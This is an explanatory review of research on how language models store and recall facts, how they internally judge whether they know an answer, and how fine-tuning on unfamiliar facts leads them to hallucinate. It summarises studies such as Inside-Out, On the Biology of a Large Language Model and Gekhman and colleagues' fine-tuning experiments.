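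Reaching a capacity of 2 bits per parameter takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact, in any wording. With 100 exposures, capacity falls to about 1 bit per parameter. Junk text reduces capacity much more for rarer facts. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, because the models learned on their own to prioritize storing the marked text.

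Other capacity estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement of about 3.6 bits per parameter and a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The second estimate is much less encouraging than Allen-Zhu and Li's, although it is based on a tenth of the repetitions they needed for full capacity.

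This fits a 2022 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that a model's accuracy on a question is linked to how often the relevant fact appears in its pre-training data. Other groups confirmed that models struggle with rare facts. Researchers usually attributed this to limited capacity, as Calderon and colleagues note, but tests of newer models by Calderon's group point to a problem with recall.

### How confident errors arise along with knowledge

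In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar invented biographies to follow a model through training. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned about 64,000 people with six attributes each. They wrote 25 sentence templates per attribute and, for each person, kept five out of training. Testing on those five showed whether the model had learned the fact or only the sentences it had seen.

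Learning went through three phases. The model first learned the general distribution of answers, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level an ideal model would reach without information about any individual. After this plateau, it began to connect people with their own attributes. The plateau lasted longer with more people, growing almost in proportion to their number.

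During the plateau, the model was learning how to look facts up. Earlier studies of trained transformers suggest that recall takes three steps: early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, the feed-forward layers retrieve information about that person, and later attention passes on the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch using the attention patterns of a model that had already passed its plateau, and the new model had no plateau. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others, and the best results came from training on a subset of people first and then on everyone.

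As soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in it. Zucchet and colleagues detected this from the loss on 16,000 held-out people, which rose above the level expected from a model with no information about them. For birth month alone, a model that gives each month a probability of 1/12 has a loss of 2.48. If it instead gives 90% to one arbitrary month, its average loss is 4.32, because the correct month usually gets a very low probability.

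The calibration argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the distribution of text the model trains on. The held-out people never appeared in that text, so nothing in training corrected the model's confidence about them. The model was still less confident about them than about people it had learned, so its confidence could still help tell the two groups apart.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its accuracy on the original people collapsed, even though it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover, but didn't prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention at all showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward memories.

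Fine-tuning on people who were already in the model's training data, but appeared only rarely, caused no such collapse. In a population of 128,000, it raised accuracy on the 120,000 less common people from about 50% to nearly 70%. These results come from small models trained only on biographies, so the loss may happen at a different speed in a large model trained on varied text.

### The reversal curse

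A model can learn that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and still fail to say who first played there. Researchers call this the reversal curse, after a paper by Berglund and colleagues, who found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Training on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" makes "Boardwalk" more likely after "Oasis", but doesn't directly make "Oasis" more likely after "Boardwalk". The key-value account predicts the same asymmetry, since a key matches the preceding text and its value promotes what follows.

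Calderon and colleagues found the effect in nearly all the models they tested. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this, because with "Oasis" among the options, a model can start from each band and check where it first played, which needs only the forward association. Either way, the information needed to answer is somewhere in the model.

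### Right answers that a model never produces

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such information inside the network. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or internal, based on its intermediate computations. If an internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

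One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the acceptable answer higher in three pairs, and the internal score did so in all eight.

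The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier trained on separate questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state. For the external score, they tried the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked.

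The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so hidden knowledge varies a lot between models. Asking a model whether an answer was true always worked better than measuring how likely it was to write that answer, so models can often recognise an answer that they would rarely produce.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. That share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

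This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The last method isn't usable in practice because someone must supply the correct answer, but its 8.3-point gain over sampling alone shows how much accuracy was lost because the models never generated correct answers that the probe would have ranked first.

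### Storage and recall in the strongest models

*Inside-Out* tested three small models, and its method needs access to a model's internals. Calderon and colleagues devised a test that doesn't, so it works on commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the fact appears. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question placed at the end. If most of its gradable answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded.

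The test for whether a model knew a fact was harder. Without the passage, the model had to answer four questions correctly most of the time, two in the original direction and two reversed. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without reasoning, collecting eight responses per question and about 4.5 million in total.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Most of these failures were false answers, since partial, unattempted and ungradable replies together made up less than 5% of the total. The prompts asked only for an answer, so these results don't fairly measure how often the models would decline in normal use.

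Rare facts were mainly a recall problem for these models. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Smaller models had much larger gaps in storage, so the older capacity explanation may well have been right for the models researchers tested in 2022.

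The design makes the difference between storage and recall look somewhat larger than it is, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four for only 75% of the facts. This can't explain the whole difference, since GPT-5 missed 17% of its encoded facts on the two forward questions alone, and rewording a question made no significant difference. The passage could also help a model guess a fact it hadn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts they judged hard to guess and turned reasoning off for this part.

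### Why reasoning helps with simple questions

Recalling where Oasis first played requires no working out, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions from each of two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

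The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the right answer each time, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is about 87%. A high pass@100 shows that the model can produce the right answer, but a user who asks once may still get a false one. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both benchmarks, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

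Part of the gain came from computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised single-answer accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Each extra token gives the network another pass to process the question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real reasoning over many attempts.

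The rest of the improvement comes from the content of the reasoning. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the remaining list to the model with reasoning off. The model then named the tenth king correctly, but it named the seventh when given filler of the same length instead. On both benchmarks, lists of related facts worked clearly better than filler, so recalling related facts seems to make the needed fact easier to retrieve.

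The neighbouring facts a model recalls can be false, however. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search-enabled model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that gap probably arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the answers. The gap looked much smaller between attempts at the same question, but did not disappear. Keeping only the attempts that recalled facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified.

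Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made correct answers more consistent in models trained to reason, which is evidence against the idea that it helps only by varying answers until one is right by luck. Reasoning also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. The benefit was largest where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, reasoning reduced the gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

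### What larger models, more data and longer reasoning can fix

Making a model larger mainly improves storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But recall failures rose as the models grew, so many of the newly stored facts still couldn't be recalled. The strongest models failed to encode only 2% to 5% of facts, so perfect storage would fix at most that share. The test covers only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so it is no evidence that models have stored nearly everything about a small firm or a little-known researcher.

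More data can supply missing facts and make stored ones easier to recall. A sentence that begins with the Boardwalk and ends with Oasis trains the model to recall the fact in the direction it lacks. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding question-and-answer pairs that the model generates from its own training text. Simply adding more text is less promising, because Allen-Zhu and Li's results imply that many low-value pages can push out facts that appear only occasionally.

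Reasoning helps models recall facts, but current models may not use it as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four reasoning models didn't do their best reasoning on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning with checkable answers could improve it. Simply reasoning for longer is less promising, because extra tokens eventually stop helping and each additional fact the model recalls is another chance for error.

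None of this helps when the training text neither contains a fact nor lets the model infer it, as with an unpublished birthday. If the model reasons for longer, it may only add supporting detail to a wrong date.

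## How a model judges whether it knows the answer

To abstain only when it lacks an answer, a model needs an internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't, and that signal has to influence what it writes. Researchers have found such signals in many models, but it is less clear how much they control the answer.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two forms of self-assessment in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In the first, the model wrote an answer, was shown that answer, and chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this confidence was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers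 that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. On short questions, it also helped to show the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. If the five disagree, the model is probably guessing, as with the three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

The second form, called P(IK) for "I know", is the model's prediction, from the question alone, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they labelled that question "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times, so the ideal prediction was two-thirds. They added an extra output to the network to make this prediction and trained the whole model on the labels.

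They measured success with AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, if one of each is picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
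| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only on trivia could predict some of its successes on other tasks, but it did much better after training on those tasks. Its probability estimates transferred less well than its ranking of which questions it was more likely to get right. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its average squared error was 0.431, while a constant prediction of 50% would have had an error of 0.25.

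P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might be high only because a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions seem to partly reflect the particular model, although general difficulty may account for much of the rest. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document.

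### A default tendency to decline

P(IK) needed special training, so it doesn't explain how an ordinary assistant decides whether to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of that decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for the network that is easier to interpret, replacing the neurons of the feed-forward layers with 30 million features. A feature is inactive on most text and often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then tested the resulting diagram by changing the same features in the original model.

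Lindsey and colleagues tested the model with a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. When they had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked in chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

In the chat version, the format activates a group of "can't answer" features that promote an apology, so the tendency to decline appears to be on by default for any user's question. The name Michael Batkin activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen this tendency and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. The word "sport" activates features that promote naming a sport, but for Batkin the features that promote an apology have a stronger effect.

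When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

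The suppression can also happen when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson, and activating them made the model hallucinate. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

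On this evidence, the model was responding to whether it recognised Karpathy's name, which is a poor guide to whether it could name one of his papers. This would also help explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment declined to answer questions about invented things but guessed when asked about obscure real ones.

The diagram shows only part of the process. Activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

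### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in open models, namely Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and treated each direction as a candidate feature.

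Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature activated on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The known and unknown labels are approximate, since a model can guess facts correctly about a player it doesn't know or fail to recall the facts it is asked for about one it does.

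To test what these features do, the researchers steered the model. Steering adds a feature's direction d to the internal vector x:

x_new = x + αd

Ferrando and colleagues set the strength, α, so that the added vector was about twice as long as x. They added the vector at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When steered with the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also declined one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Steering with the known-entity feature made the model decline only slightly less often overall, but it also made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

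The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they found changed the chat model's behaviour. Pre-training seems to produce a signal for familiar names, perhaps because the signal helps predict text. Post-training may then link that signal to declining to answer. This fits the Batkin example, where the same model guesses in one format and declines in the other.

The signal may affect recall too. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the later attention heads, which pass on the retrieved fact, attend less to the entity's name, even for known entities. The known-entity feature had the opposite effect. But a model with an internal signal of unfamiliarity can't necessarily report it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones.

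### Steering compared with normal operation

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the steering effects in Polish. Pushing the internal state towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" on unknown and invented entities lowered the rate from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Random directions of the same length, used as a control, never produced a Polish refusal and turned the output into nonsense, so the effect depends on the direction of the push and not only on its size.

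A stronger objection is that steering can create behaviour the model doesn't ordinarily produce in that way. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested Ferrando and colleagues' two Gemma 2 2B features at the values the features take on ordinary questions. They copied the unknown-entity feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one, and compared the rise in abstention with the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the value raises abstention on the known ones to 17%, the feature reproduces a tenth of the 70-point difference.

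Che and Li confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering with the unknown-entity feature causes abstention. When set to values that occur naturally, though, either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. Copying the known-entity feature's value from an entity's common name to a rare alias also failed to restore the accuracy seen with the common name. The test did detect an effect for a separate direction linked to refusing instructions, so it isn't just too insensitive.

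The model could still use familiarity in a form that one feature doesn't capture. Che and Li also tested the average difference between the internal vectors for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this difference had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern was reversed. When several parts of a network carry the same information, removing it from one part may change little, so a weak removal result doesn't rule out a role for familiarity. It does mean the model probably doesn't have one switch for known names and another for unknown ones. Che and Li also cite a replication on Alibaba's Qwen models, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

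A model can also use different directions to detect an unknown entity and to act on that detection. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear classifier separated invented entities from real ones perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, but steering along the classifier's direction barely changed the model's behaviour. Another direction made the model decline to answer but was a weak detector. Across four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20. The paper attributes the failure to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output and overpowers the signal that the entity is unknown. The gap between detection and control exists before instruction tuning, so post-training did not create it.

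### Why a model answers despite the signal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether a model leans towards answering or abstaining just before it writes its first token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

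The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. These models had information about which questions were unanswerable, but too little of it reached the output.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by putting an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close all of them. The gates that resisted this pressure marked the components that mattered, a median of 5.2% of the total. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the answering components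 tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold barely reduced answers to unanswerable ones.

This differs from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining is the default and recognition suppresses it. In both accounts, answering competes with abstaining, and the balance may depend on post-training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested several models on people with varying public recognition. Some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography. A circuit found in one model may therefore work differently, or have much less effect, in another.

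The studies also used different kinds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer, passages that lack the answer, and multi-step problems with a supporting document removed. Recognising that a passage lacks the answer is a different task from recognising that one can't recall someone's birthday. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the research by whether a model declines because a question is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge, or because the request conflicts with human values. Most of these studies looked at one cause at a time, so results about refusing harmful requests don't necessarily apply to questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

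### Learned associations that override the question

A familiarity signal is least useful when the model knows a lot about the subject but answers from the wrong association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge about the subject, and much less whether its answer is true. False answers that draw on this knowledge therefore resemble correct ones internally. After a model was trained to decline to answer when its hallucinations didn't draw on knowledge about the subject, it declined only 28% of the time when they did.

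Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested commercial models for errors of this kind. They wrote descriptions that could fit either of two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a model might have to say whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi was the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity suggests Einstein. For each of the 2,925 questions, they also asked the model two others, one per scientist, to check whether it knew the deciding fact.

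| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong overall | Wrong when it knew both facts | Share of errors in which it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
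| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Ignorance can't explain many of these errors, although some correct answers to the separate questions may have been lucky guesses. The models also had little trouble with the comparison itself. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors and the worst error rate was 3.4%. The models had difficulty retrieving the right fact and applying it while a competing association was active. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek greatly, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the other models'.

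Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which the association that was more frequent in pre-training determines the answer. Their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, and most of the conclusion follows from that assumption. They could not check how often the associations occurred, because the companies' training data aren't public. In all eight settings, there were fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results. Hu and colleagues suggest that more specific associations compete, such as those linking a person to a prize or an institution.

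The same group also tried to detect these errors in Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that read the model's internal states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and methods based on uncertainty or disagreement between answers had 0.53 to 0.58, close to chance. A model that answers confidently from the wrong association may thus show little internal sign of the error. But the models always had to give one of two names, so the test doesn't measure how often they would have abstained if allowed.

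## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seldom know which facts the model has stored, so their answers may include facts it has not learned. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a 2023 talk that this mismatch teaches models to hallucinate. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts, and SFT to learning a function that looks up facts in the graph and turns them into answers.

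Suppose one training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that has already stored this fact learns to say what it has stored. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives "Solo". If the model never stored that title, it learns to produce a film title without any basis for one. Both answers are true, so checking the training examples for errors wouldn't prevent this. Researchers call training a model to imitate example answers behaviour cloning, and Leo Gao raised a similar concern about it in 2021.

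Schulman's conjecture is about questions that a model can't answer. The best-known experiments instead measure whether a model starts to give wrong answers to questions it could answer before. These two kinds of error probably have different causes.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions from the EntityQuestions benchmark, such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

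They first had to find out which answers the model already knew. Their method, SLiCK, puts each question to the model after four worked examples, and repeats this with ten different sets of examples. Each time, it records the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. These sort the facts into four categories:

| Category | Most likely answer | Example | Share of facts |
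|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right, but some sampled answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and no sampled answer is either | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

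"Unknown" means the model never produced the correct answer in these attempts. Some of these facts may still be in its parameters, like the hidden knowledge described in *Inside-Out*. The label still works well in practice, since the model got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning on other facts.

### What learning unknown facts does to known ones

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with different shares of Unknown facts, and trained a copy of the model on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the set). No person, place or answer appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant that the model was failing on facts it had known before. Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" in this narrower sense.

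The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the remaining Unknown examples. A larger share of Unknown facts in the training data reduced accuracy more when training ran longer.

A set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could explain the lower accuracy. To check this, the Unknown facts were removed from each set and the model was trained again on the rest. The Unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them. When training stopped at peak accuracy, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model trained without them was clearly more accurate, and the gap grew with the share removed.

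A simple formula described the trade-off well, accounting for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the facts in a training set are known and half are Unknown, and the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the Unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05, or 39.8%. Once the model has learned all the facts, the formula gives 36.4%. With such a training set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training, a similar drop from a higher starting point.

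Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time. The table shows test accuracy in per cent at the early stopping point and, after the arrow, at the end of 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
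| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results and made the model more reliable on other facts it had only partly mastered. SFT therefore teaches the model a style of answering and, depending on the facts chosen, also changes how well it uses the knowledge it has stored.

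The model also got worse at kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. For example, learning the locations of places it didn't know made it worse at saying who founded a company. The formula still fitted, but the estimated harm from learning Unknown facts fell from 8.3 to 3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support, as Schulman had suggested.

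They tested only one model, on short answers, but other groups have since found related effects. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues on longer answers and by Wu and colleagues on single claims within ordinary instruction data. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues found that training a model even on facts it has already stored, if it has stored them poorly, can make it pay less attention to the subject of a question and give a generic, plausible answer.

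### How answers to unfamiliar questions form

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested Schulman's conjecture more directly, by looking at what a model says when it lacks the answer. They reasoned that a model can reduce its training loss on unfamiliar examples without learning the facts in them. It only has to learn which answers are common among such examples and give those answers regardless of the question. They call this a "blind guess":

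blind guess = the single answer distribution P that minimises the total loss over all unfamiliar examples

When a model does not know the answers to its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, its best blind guess is to match how often each answer appears in them. Suppose the examples all ask for a stranger's month of birth, and the months are equally common. The best blind guess gives each month a probability of 1/12 and "I don't know" a probability of zero. If the examples all answer "I don't know" instead, the model can reduce the loss to zero by giving that answer a probability of 1. The hypothesis is that it then does the same with unfamiliar questions after training.

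Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both fine-tuned models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards choosing evenly among the four letters, and the second towards choosing only between B and C.

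They then trained the model on trivia questions with three versions of the answers. When every example had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. In the third version, the same number of examples were labelled "I don't know" but were chosen without regard to familiarity, and the model declined to answer familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. The calibrated learner in the pre-training proofs behaves the same way.

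The pattern also held in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four choices scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, which made guessing the better choice, and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

Reward models had the same weakness. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were correct answers, it rated unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were false. Kang and colleagues found that such overestimates did more harm in later training than underestimates. They built reward models that were less prone to overestimates, and language models trained with them wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

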